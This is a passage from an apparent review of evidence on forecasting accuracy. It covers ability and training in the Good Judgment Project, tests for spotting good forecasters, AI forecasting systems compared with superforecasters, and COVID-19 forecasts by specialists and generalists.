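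The volunteers' range of knowledge was restricted too. People who volunteer to spend nine months forecasting world politics already follow the news, and these volunteers got 82% and 76% of the items right on the two knowledge tests. Tetlock's Berkeley students, who knew very little, did worse than random guessing. A sample of the whole population would probably have shown larger effects for both ability and knowledge, but we can't tell from these data which would have grown more.

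### An hour of training

The strongest evidence that habits improve accuracy comes from the training, because the researchers assigned it at random. It took less than an hour and taught people to start from comparison classes (groups of similar past cases), look for historical trends, average independent estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and watch for common biases.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the first of these with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US intelligence agencies said it was highly probable that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers treated this as certain. At the time, only about 13% of the world's countries and about 17% of those in the Middle East had such weapons. These low rates should have made near-certainty harder to justify, though they wouldn't have settled the question, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s.

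Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four years. Chang and colleagues put the improvement in Brier scores at 6 to 11%, though their figures for the second year show 12%. In that year the untrained group averaged 0.39 on the 0 to 2 scale and the trained group 0.34. The trained forecasters didn't spend more time on the task. In the fourth year they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on it, while untrained forecasters reported 4.1.

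Training helped people of high and low ability about equally, except in the first year, when the most able gained a little less. Someone choosing forecasters can therefore expect to benefit from both selecting for ability and training.

It's harder to say which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were the most accurate, while those that relied on political reasoning, such as identifying the powerful players and their preferences, were no better than the rest. But which boxes people ticked depended partly on their circumstances. Forecasts with the "post-mortem" box ticked had the worst scores, probably because people write post-mortems after getting something wrong. Similarly, questions with an obvious comparison class may just be easier.

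The gains were also smaller in the third and fourth years, after the team added the political reasoning material. Other things changed at the same time, so the smaller gains don't prove that the new material was useless, but there is no sign that it helped.

### Superforecasters

The project chose its superforecasters by their forecasting results, regardless of their test scores. If those results had been mostly luck, the superforecasters' accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years running. The researchers concluded that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created", because selection found able, motivated people and the elite teams then made them better forecasters.

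Elite forecasters' combined forecasts were also more accurate. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared aggregate forecasts from the fourth year, when 261 elite forecasters and 834 ordinary ones answered the same 136 questions. Some worked in prediction markets and the rest in teams that entered probabilities directly. On the 0 to 2 scale, the ordinary crowds scored 0.215 in the market and 0.203 in teams, while the elite crowds scored 0.173 and 0.156. The elite crowds scored about 21% better overall, despite being less than a third of the size. The difference between markets and teams was not statistically significant.

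The project's formula for combining team forecasts could give extra weight to people with good past scores, frequent updates, more time on the website, or high marks on the ability and knowledge tests. When the researchers set the weights to minimise error, past accuracy mattered much more than the other factors. The most accurate ordinary forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. Test scores therefore don't add much once a forecaster has a long record.

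Atanasov and colleagues also found that choosing the right people mattered more than the method of combining their forecasts. A plain average of the elite teams' forecasts scored 15% better than the full formula applied to the ordinary teams.

### Did they beat the intelligence analysts?

The review by technicalities and colleagues found that much of superforecasters' reported lead of about 30% over US intelligence analysts came from the formula that combined the project's forecasts. That makes the lead weaker evidence that good judgment matters more than specialist knowledge.

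The claim first appeared in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who relied on an unnamed participant. People later traced it to a study by Seth Goldstein, IARPA's manager for the tournament, and colleagues, in which the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than an internal prediction market for analysts on 139 questions. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that came out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared. They don't know what Ignatius had seen.

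Goldstein's team had picked the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, but this probably mattered little, because several of the others came within 2% of it. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the consultancy behind the review, returned to the question in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the US think tank IFP. They reported that in a like-for-like comparison the advantage fell to about 10% and was not statistically significant.

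After the review appeared, Good Judgment confirmed that Goldstein's study had no group made up only of superforecasters. But in 2024, Atanasov and colleagues still cited the study as showing that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

The claim could still be roughly right. In the fourth year, superforecasters in a prediction market were 20% better than ordinary forecasters in a similar market. If ordinary forecasters were between 0 and 10% better than the analysts, as the like-for-like comparison suggests, superforecasters would have been 20 to 28% better than the analysts. But this estimate combines results from different years and questions, and nobody compared superforecasters with the analysts directly.

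The analysts may not have been typical either. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a 2019 commentary, describes them as a small, self-selected part of the profession. Analysts who choose to trade in a forecasting market probably like numerical forecasts and may be better at them than their colleagues. Pay could also have affected the results, since the project's volunteers received gift certificates for taking part.

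Even the corrected result gives specialists little support, because secret information gave the analysts no clear advantage. One exception is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, US intelligence was already warning of a notable risk that Russia would invade, while users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022. That is a single case, chosen because the analysts were right, but it's the kind of question where satellite images and intercepted messages would help most.

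### From world politics to technology

The project's results on ability and training probably carry over to technology better than its results on updating. Half of the tournament's questions closed within 82 days, whereas a forecast of the price of solar panels in 2040 has to be made long before most of the evidence arrives. The 2040 forecast therefore resembles a first forecast in the tournament. Someone who revises it every year can still benefit from updating, but a company that has to choose a factory site now can't wait for the revisions.

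Training in comparison classes should help where there are enough similar cases. A forecaster estimating when a new type of reactor will open can look up how late earlier reactors were. The training will help less with a general-purpose household robot, because forecasters would first have to agree whether the right comparison is the washing machine, the car or the industrial robot.

The result on knowledge is the hardest to apply to technology forecasting. The tests covered current affairs around the world, so a good score showed that someone was well informed but not that they were a specialist. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare Korea scholars with other people on questions about Korea. The equivalent in technology would be a quiz on batteries, vaccines, chips and rockets, which a person could do well on without being able to design any of them. The study therefore supports the value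 of being well informed about technology, but it doesn't show whether a battery chemist would forecast batteries more accurately.

Specialists may also be better at choosing which questions to ask, which this kind of tournament can't measure. A blog post titled *Drivers of Prediction Accuracy in World Politics…Keep digging, Tetlock!* criticises the research for testing only who best answers a set of questions, and not who decides which questions to ask. The post is about intelligence failures, where agencies are often surprised by things they never thought to investigate, but the criticism applies at least as well to technology. IARPA wrote the tournament's questions, so nobody earned credit for noticing that an important one was missing. A battery chemist who knows that a new design depends on a material no factory can yet make in bulk would ask when that will change, while a good generalist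 might instead extrapolate the price of existing batteries.

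## Tests of reasoning ability in people and in AI models

The Good Judgment Project needed about nine months and a hundred questions to identify its superforecasters. A company that wants a forecast of next year's chip supply can't wait that long, so researchers have looked for tests that can pick out good forecasters before they forecast anything.

### Test scores against a track record

In 2018 and 2019, IARPA ran a follow-up tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and randomly assigned participants to research teams. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analysed the participants assigned to their own team. In the first season, 326 volunteers took a 51-minute set of tests and then forecast on up to 188 geopolitical questions. In the second season, 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, took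 a shorter set of tests and worked on 398 questions.

Among the volunteers, scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test had a correlation of 0.20 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation was 0.15 for each of the numeracy, matrix puzzle and number series tests. Among the paid workers, it was 0.28 for numeracy and 0.30 for number series. The higher scorer of two randomly chosen people is the better forecaster about 55% of the time when the correlation is 0.15, and about 60% of the time when it is 0.30.

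The correlations may have been higher in the second season because participants varied more in ability. Only 11% of the paid workers had a bachelor's degree, whereas people who volunteer for a forecasting tournament tend to be good at this sort of puzzle. But the paid workers also answered about 55 questions each, compared with 14 for the volunteers, so their accuracy was easier to measure. The data don't show how much each difference contributed.

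Scores on two political knowledge quizzes correlated only 0.11 and 0.10 with forecasting accuracy. This is weak evidence against the value of knowledge, because the quizzes were unreliable. The first had a reliability of 0.44. The second, with 15 true-or-false items, had a reliability of zero, so a person's answers to some items did not predict how they would do on the others.

The researchers also found that after only 20 questions had closed, forecasters' past accuracy predicted their later accuracy better than their test scores did. On a final set of questions that the researchers had held back, accuracy correlated 0.22 with test scores in the first season and 0.21 in the second, compared with 0.41 and 0.55 for past accuracy. Adding test scores to past accuracy didn't improve the predictions.

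Tests were more useful for combining forecasts. In the first season, the plain average of the group's forecasts scored 0.271 on the 0 to 2 Brier scale. Giving more weight to people with good test scores improved this to 0.239, while weighting by track record improved it to 0.238. In the second season, test weights improved the score only from 0.339 to 0.331, while track records improved it to 0.324. Even a small gain could justify an hour of testing for technology questions on which nobody has a track record.

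### Agreement with the crowd

Atanasov and Himmelstein gathered 89 published correlations between forecasting accuracy and possible predictors of it. The studies used different questions and different people, so the reviewers also compared many of the predictors in one dataset of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who had worked alone. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and checked how well measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. They compared test scores and biographical facts with accuracy directly, because these don't depend on the questions.

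| Measure | What went with better accuracy | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Better scores | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the crowd, all forecasts | Closer to the crowd | 0.60 |
| Agreement with the crowd, first forecasts | Closer to the crowd | 0.52 |
| Size of updates | Smaller steps | 0.45 |
| Frequency of updates | More updates | 0.32 |
| Ability tests combined | Higher scores | 0.27 |
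| Conscientiousness (self-rated) | Lower ratings | 0.13 |
| Political knowledge tests | Higher scores | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | No clear difference | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | No difference | 0.00 |

Ability tests predicted accuracy better than any other measure of a person taken before the tournament, but much less well than measures of how the person forecast during it. Two free tests, of numeracy and cognitive reflection, predicted accuracy as well as a set that included commercial tests.

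Scoring forecasters by their agreement with the crowd could be especially useful in technology, because it doesn't require waiting for the outcome. A forecaster's score is the squared distance between their probability and the crowd's. If the crowd gives a 30% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2040, someone who says 35% gets a better score today than someone who says 90%. The method relies on the crowd's forecasts being fairly accurate.

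Scoring forecasters by how closely they agree with the crowd can miss specialists. A materials scientist who gives a reactor a 5% chance of working because she knows that no available alloy can survive in it gets a worse score than someone who repeats the consensus. Agreeing with a poorly informed crowd is also a weak sign of skill. The evidence for this method comes from political questions that closed within months, on which crowds were fairly accurate.

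The review also covers some forecasts closer to technology, including a study of clinical trials. Physicians who had worked on a trial were slightly less accurate than independent observers at predicting whether the treatment would work, though the difference was not statistically significant. The h-index, which measures how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work, had no correlation with accuracy in that study and a correlation of 0.15 in another life-science study. The trial comparison shows that closeness to a project didn't help, but it doesn't show that medical training is useless, because everyone in it probably knew a lot of medicine.

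### A one-hour forecasting test

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that includes Tetlock, has built a one-hour test of forecasting ability. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scores on it explain 75% of the differences in people's accuracy in forecasting a wide variety of events. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87, compared with 0.27 for the combined ability tests in the talent-spotting study.

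The comparison is less striking than it looks, because the test includes real forecasting questions as well as reasoning tasks. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, explains that test-takers answer the forecasting questions by giving five rising values for a future quantity, which together show how likely they think each range is. Part of the test's predictive power therefore comes from using some forecasts to predict others, and the forecasting questions take a month or more to close. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a Telling the Future blog post about an earlier version of the test, Robert de Neufville, who took part in the Good Judgment Project, reports that the whole test explained more than 60% of the differences in accuracy and the reasoning tasks alone about 40%. Even 40% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.63.

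Some of the tasks are familiar tests of pattern-finding and reasoning with probabilities. Others are closer to what forecasters do. One tests for denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a bigger chance than 1 in 10 because nine is more than one. Another tests Bayesian reasoning, adjusting a base rate by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Suppose one in ten devices reaches the market, and a good trial result is three times as likely for devices that will reach it as for those that won't. After a good result, the odds of reaching the market rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance, though many people would guess something much higher.

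Sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. This makes it harder to treat ability and habits as competing explanations for accuracy. Some people already have the skill of starting from a base rate, but the Good Judgment Project also taught it in less than an hour of training. The test may therefore measure skills that less able forecasters could learn.

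The test is better at finding bad forecasters than at ranking good ones. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) reports that the reasoning tests were generally more informative about people of below-average skill, with the reflection and denominator-neglect tasks especially informative. The full test does identify some very good forecasters. The top 20% of test-takers were about as accurate as proven superforecasters, and two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, though selecting only the top quarter would have missed the other third.

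### IQ and predictions about one's own life

Most of these studies used people who had chosen to forecast, while the economist Chris Dawson used a representative sample of people over 50 in England. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), he analysed how likely 3,946 of them thought they were to live to certain ages. People with higher IQs made smaller errors and gave less erratic answers. According to NDTV's *Shocking Link Found Between Low IQ And Bad Life Choices*, people in the lowest 2.5% by IQ made errors more than twice as large as those made by people in the top 2.5%.

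Dawson also tried to show that IQ was the cause. People inherit genetic variants from their parents roughly at random, so variants linked to IQ should be less correlated with lifestyle and income than IQ scores are. Dawson got the same result when predicting people's errors from these variants. This is better evidence of causation than a plain correlation, though the variants might affect accuracy other than through IQ. Some of them are linked to education and also capture other traits that help people do well at school.

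The study avoids range restriction, but it measures accuracy in an unusual way. University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* explains that Dawson compared people's estimates of their own survival with official life tables, which give the average chance of survival at each age. He controlled for health, lifestyle and genetic longevity, but didn't check who actually died. A woman with a heart condition that the survey missed could give a sensibly low estimate and be scored as inaccurate.

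People with high IQs may also know more about how long others tend to live, so knowledge may explain part of the effect. The largest gap is between people at opposite ends of the whole population's IQ range. An engineer and a superforecaster are both near the top, where a difference in IQ probably matters less. Dawson's result is a reason to avoid forecasters with very weak reasoning, but it can't be used to rank a panel of professionals.

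### Separating the model from the method

AI forecasters are programs that use a language model to estimate probabilities. Researchers can run the same forecasting method on a weak model or a strong one, which is close to raising a person's intelligence without changing their methods, something researchers can't do. They can also test the same model with and without help.

A scaffold is the software around a model that controls what it reads, how many times it answers and what happens to the answers. A typical one, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant articles. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

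Many scaffolds also recalibrate the final forecast, adjusting it to correct for the system's past errors. If events forecast at 70% have happened 80% of the time, the software moves a new 70% forecast towards 80%. The human equivalent of a scaffold is good forecasting habits and some fresh knowledge.

### How AI forecasters now compare with the best people

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of 1,000 regularly updated questions about events that hadn't happened yet, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Superforecasters were well ahead at first. They still led in October 2025, scoring 0.081 on the Brier scale (0 to 1, lower is better) against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model.

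By July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Cassi system was also the first to rank above that median on market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half of the benchmark consists of dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. In early results, seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on these questions.

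For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is also compatible with a real but modest human lead. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

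Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that some market questions can be answered from records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever. *Not So Fast* also argues that models may copy the market price they see, since forecasts by GPT-4.5 had correlated 0.994 with it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the suspicion of copying on the 527 forecasters in the benchmark. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after Dominus adjusted for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. The market questions therefore give little evidence that either the best systems or the superforecasters have insight of their own.

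Metaculus compares bots, its name for automated forecasters, with professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. Its scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what actually happened. A lead of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving it 70% and 57%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the bot team against the professionals:

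| Season | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

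Individually, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the right bots also mattered, as choosing the right people had in the Good Judgment Project. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Bots also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) described changing his mind after writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By 20 August, a bot led the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the spring Cup, so he has a stake in the subject. A Cup has only about fifty questions, too few to separate skill from luck among the leaders.

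Professionals can use language models too, so these results may not be a pure comparison of people with machines. In an earlier experiment with 991 people, access to a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28%.

### Better models or better prompts?

Metaculus brought together eleven of its own analyses in May 2026. In its first four tournaments, the biggest difference between good and bad bots was whether they used a frontier model, meaning one of the strongest available. Simple bots that gave such a model a single prompt finished in the top five. In experiments, automatically improved prompts did not raise a weaker model to the level of a frontier one. Prompts that told the model to use Bayesian reasoning did worse than others, although the sample was small.

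The public leaderboard in Metaculus' *FutureEval* gives a cleaner comparison because every model gets the same prompt. On it, GPT-5.1 scored about 16 points higher than GPT-4o. Good scaffolds made a smaller difference: in the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds beat the same kind of model without one by 5 to 11 points a question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to around nine months of progress in the models.

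Scaffolding seemed to matter more once most bot makers had a strong model. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 who answered a survey were using frontier models, and Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that scaffold design made a much larger difference at that point. This is range restriction again, because most of the bots ran on similar models and differed mainly in method. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were more like these later bots. They already had the ability, which may partly explain why their habits looked so important.

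Some habits that helped the bots also help people. Among the prize winners, 40% of the top fifteen calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. Winners called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for other entrants, and 86% of winners averaged several forecasts. The hours spent building a bot barely correlated with its score (0.08).

### Does this show that ability matters more than method?

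The AI results suggest that better models improved forecasting accuracy more than better prompts did over the past two years. They don't show that reasoning ability alone was responsible, because a newer and larger model usually reasons better but was also trained on more text, and more recent text. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 therefore increases both knowledge and reasoning ability.

Other evidence shows that even strong models depend heavily on up-to-date knowledge. When AIA Forecaster's developers removed its access to search in a live test, its Brier scores became 3.6 times as bad. In a separate benchmark, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data became out of date. Winning bots also tended to use more research sources.

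Training on forecasting questions can make up for some of the difference in general ability between models. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained a smaller public model on questions with known answers, rewarding it for accurate forecasts. The trained model matched the forecasting accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger general model. Mantic measured this on past questions, so the result may not hold for new ones. If it does, it fits Kahneman and Klein's view that quick, clear feedback builds skill, although a model can get more feedback in days than a person gets in a career.

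These comparisons also include no direct AI equivalent of a domain expert. Frontier models are trained on textbooks from every field, so comparing a specialist with a generalist would require two models with equal reasoning ability, only one of them trained on chemistry, for example. No ForecastBench or Metaculus result isolates the effect of domain knowledge in this way.

It is hard to check how far these findings apply to long-range technology forecasts. Metaculus's tournaments mix questions on science, technology and AI with questions on health and geopolitics, and the scored questions in its spring 2026 round all closed by May. Testing a model on old technology questions doesn't solve the problem, because a model asked in 2026 to forecast the 2020 price of solar panels as if it were 2010 was trained on text that includes the answer. Telling it to ignore the answer doesn't work either.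 One experiment that Metaculus cites found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes.

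## COVID-19: disease specialists and generalists forecasting the same events

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could ask specialists and generalists the same questions and check the answers within weeks or months. Most of the questions were about cases and deaths, which behave differently from technology, but some were about when a vaccine would arrive and how well it would work.

### British experts and the British public

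*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone estimated four quantities for the end of 2020, then gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The public also took a numeracy test, so the researchers could compare the experts with the most numerate quarter of the public.

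The table gives each group's median estimate and, in brackets, the share of people whose range contained the outcome.

| Question | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
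| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

The experts' central estimates were the most accurate on every question, but their ranges were far too narrow. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the most numerate laypeople and 0.5 for the whole public sample.

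Recchia and colleagues think the experts may have done well on the two fatality rates because they had seen early estimates of them. Deaths were the only one of the four outcomes that officials counted directly; the researchers derived the other three from a later study of fatality rates. The experts' median forecast of deaths was too low by a factor of 2.5, and that of the most numerate laypeople by a factor of 3. The difference between the groups' proportional errors was not statistically significant.

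Numeracy helped the public on every question, but the experts still did much better. Their ranges contained the outcome more often than those of the public sample as a whole, and the most numerate quarter of the public closed only about a seventh of that gap. This suggests that knowledge matters more than ability when a question is technical and most people know little about it. The comparison is rough, because the researchers didn't test the experts' numeracy, which was probably high.

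The experts also did better as a group. The researchers averaged each group's ranges into a single probability distribution and scored how closely it fitted the outcome. The experts' error score was 22% lower than that of the most numerate laypeople on deaths, 10% lower on infections, and 72% and 83% lower on the fatality rates.

The survey probably exaggerates how overconfident people are when they forecast carefully. Neither group had much incentive to be accurate, and everyone gave a single best estimate before a range, which tends to keep the range close to that estimate. Overconfident forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, four of seven published "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred.

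### Surveys of infectious-disease modellers

The people in the British survey had a broad range of jobs, and only 19 were epidemiologists. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, chose only researchers who had spent much of their careers modelling infectious disease. Between February and May 2020, 41 of them answered at least one of thirteen weekly surveys about the United States, and about 19 took part each week.

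Individual modellers forecast poorly at first. McAndrew and Reich compared them with an imaginary unskilled forecaster who spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers any modeller had suggested. In forecasts of the number of cases at the end of the week, the median modeller did worse than this benchmark in the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight. The benchmark can't stand in for a layperson, because its limits came from the modellers. It probably did well early on because its range was wide while most modellers were guessing too low. In one March survey, 15 of the 18 modellers gave a highest plausible figure for 29 March that was below the actual count of 139,061.

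McAndrew and Reich also averaged the modellers' probability distributions with equal weight. The median of this combined forecast was 51% too low on average in the first four surveys. Over the next nine it was 2.5% too high on average, though errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. The modellers began receiving weekly feedback in March, which gave them the quick, clear results that Kahneman and Klein think experts need. The epidemic was also growing more slowly by then, which made the next week's count easier to predict.

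The aggregate forecast had wider ranges than most of the individual forecasts in it, because averaging forecasts that disagree spreads out the probability. Its 90% ranges contained the number of cases in all thirteen weeks, which may mean they were too wide. Its 80% ranges were less reliable. The range for 22 March ran from about 7,000 to 24,000 cases, but the count was 33,404.

Pooling also helped forecast how many Americans would die by the end of the year. The aggregate's median ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000 in five surveys, below the actual toll of 336,802. But in mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the aggregate gave about a 45% chance to more than 250,000 deaths. A model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000.

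Giving more weight to the modellers with the best records didn't improve the aggregate much, because the same people weren't consistently accurate. The Good Judgment Project gained a lot from this kind of weighting, but its forecasters had answered far more questions.

### Generalists on the modellers' questions

Metaculus users answered the same questions as the experts from the tenth survey onwards. Metaculus reported that on four questions about ranges of case numbers, its users' aggregate forecast had an average Brier score of 0.30 on the 0 to 2 scale, compared with 0.66 for the experts' aggregate. On four questions that asked for a number, the Metaculus median was off by 11% on average and the experts' median by 26%.

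The second comparison depends heavily on one question, about daily cases in Georgia in May. Metaculus counted the experts as 58% too high because their median forecast was 1,044 and the outcome was 659. But the experts made that forecast on the assumption that Georgia would loosen its restrictions. McAndrew and Reich judged that the state's actions were closer to the other scenario, for which the experts had forecast 487, and put the error at 18%. Without this question, the average error is about 13% for Metaculus and 15% for the experts, and the experts were closer on two of the three remaining questions.

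Metaculus's lead on the other four questions also looks larger because the site left out a fifth question. As worded, that question asked for the previous day's case count, and some users answered it as written while others answered the intended question. With it included, the average scores are 0.46 for Metaculus and about 0.7 for the experts.

The two groups also differed in motivation. Metaculus users had 30 hours to answer, and the top fifteen in the first three weeks would win hoodies, with water bottles to follow, according to dan's announcement of the contest, *The Lightning Round Tournament*. The modellers were busy people answering a survey during an emergency. Metaculus users also chose to enter a forecasting contest, so they probably enjoyed forecasting more than the typical modeller.

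The experts' forecast of year-end deaths was closer. Recchia and colleagues report that in early May the experts' median was 256,000 and the Metaculus users' was 197,000. The experts' 80% range was also much wider, from 118,000 to 1.2 million, compared with 120,000 to 460,000. Both ranges contained the outcome. Metaculus users may have been better at following the weekly numbers, and the experts may have better understood how long an epidemic could last, but one long-range question can't settle this.

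### Human forecasts and statistical models

Later studies compared crowds with ensembles, which combine the forecasts of many statistical and epidemiological models. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, collected forecasts from 404 users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, between January and June 2021. The crowd's median forecast was off by an average of 33.5% for weekly US cases and 7% for deaths, compared with 32.8% and 10% for an ensemble of up to 48 models. With only six forecasts of each kind, these differences are too small to show which was more accurate.

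The crowd did worst where it had little information. Its forecasts of how common new variants would become were off by 57% on average. The crowd's median was closer to the outcome than 62% of individual forecasts, a smaller advantage than people often expect from combining forecasts.

Researchers also compared crowd forecasts with models in Europe. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, which summarises those studies, reports that people tended to beat the models on cases in Germany, Poland and the UK, but did worse than the ensembles on deaths. The pattern was the same among forecasters who described themselves as experts. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks in a fairly regular way, which a model can calculate, whereas cases depend more on how people and governments behave. Neither advantage was large. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the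 crowd and the ensemble performed about equally well overall, and the result changed with the details of the scoring.

### When would a vaccine arrive?

Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University asked vaccine specialists for dates in late June and early July 2020, when no vaccine had finished a large trial. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, report the answers of 28 specialists, who had worked with vaccines for a median of 25 years. Each gave a soonest date, a best guess and a latest date for three milestones in the US or Canada. Kish (2020), in *McGill-CMU Study*, lists the typical answers:

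| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

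All three events happened before the soonest date the typical specialist gave, though the last did so only narrowly. The specialists' ranges were again too narrow, but nobody told them how likely the event should be to fall outside the range, so their calibration can't be measured as precisely as in the British survey.

The public expected almost the same dates as the specialists. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, asked about 2,000 Americans and Canadians the same questions. The median date for public availability of a vaccine was August 2021 among Americans and September 2021 among Canadians. These were slightly better than the specialists' median, but not significantly so in statistical terms. The researchers think the public had picked up the experts' view from the news, so the agreement doesn't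 show that laypeople could have forecast the dates unaided.

Although the medians matched, individual forecasts varied widely. More than half of the laypeople gave a date for public availability outside the specialists' typical range. The specialists were more accurate about the first large trial, which succeeded. They gave it a 40% chance of failing, compared with the public's 55%.

Superforecasters were even more pessimistic that spring. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say*, on 25 May 2020 Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 9% chance that the US would distribute enough vaccine for 25 million people by the end of March 2021. They gave 34% for the end of September 2021 and 63% for the end of March 2022, so their median was about January 2022. The US distributed that much vaccine early in 2021, so the 9% forecast scores 1.66 on the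 0 to 2 Brier scale.

The vaccine specialists seem to have been closer. They expected the general public to have access by autumn 2021, which would take far more doses than 25 million people need. But Kimmelman's group asked them a month later, when more was known, and asked different questions. The superforecasters could also revise their forecasts, and by September they gave a 70% chance of enough doses for 25 million people by April 2021, which scores 0.18. The same superforecasters had done well on the spread of the virus. In early February they gave a 77% chance of more than 100,000 cases worldwide by 20 March, when the total was 266,000.

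### Vaccine specialists against trained forecasters

In the fairest comparison, both groups made their forecasts on the same website. For *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing of a COVID-19 vaccine*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu recruited ten specialists in vaccines and infectious disease and eleven forecasters from the top 1% of Metaculus users. Between June and September 2020, both groups answered 26 questions about vaccines and treatments.

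The researchers ranked every forecast on each question from 0 to 1, with higher ranks for better forecasts. On the first six questions they could score, individual forecasters had an average rank of 0.56 and individual specialists 0.48. Combining each group's forecasts narrowed the gap, to 0.56 for the forecasters' aggregate and 0.53 for the specialists'. An aggregate of both groups did best, at 0.58. The specialists' aggregate did better than the forecasters' on both questions about approval dates but worse on both questions about how well vaccines would work.

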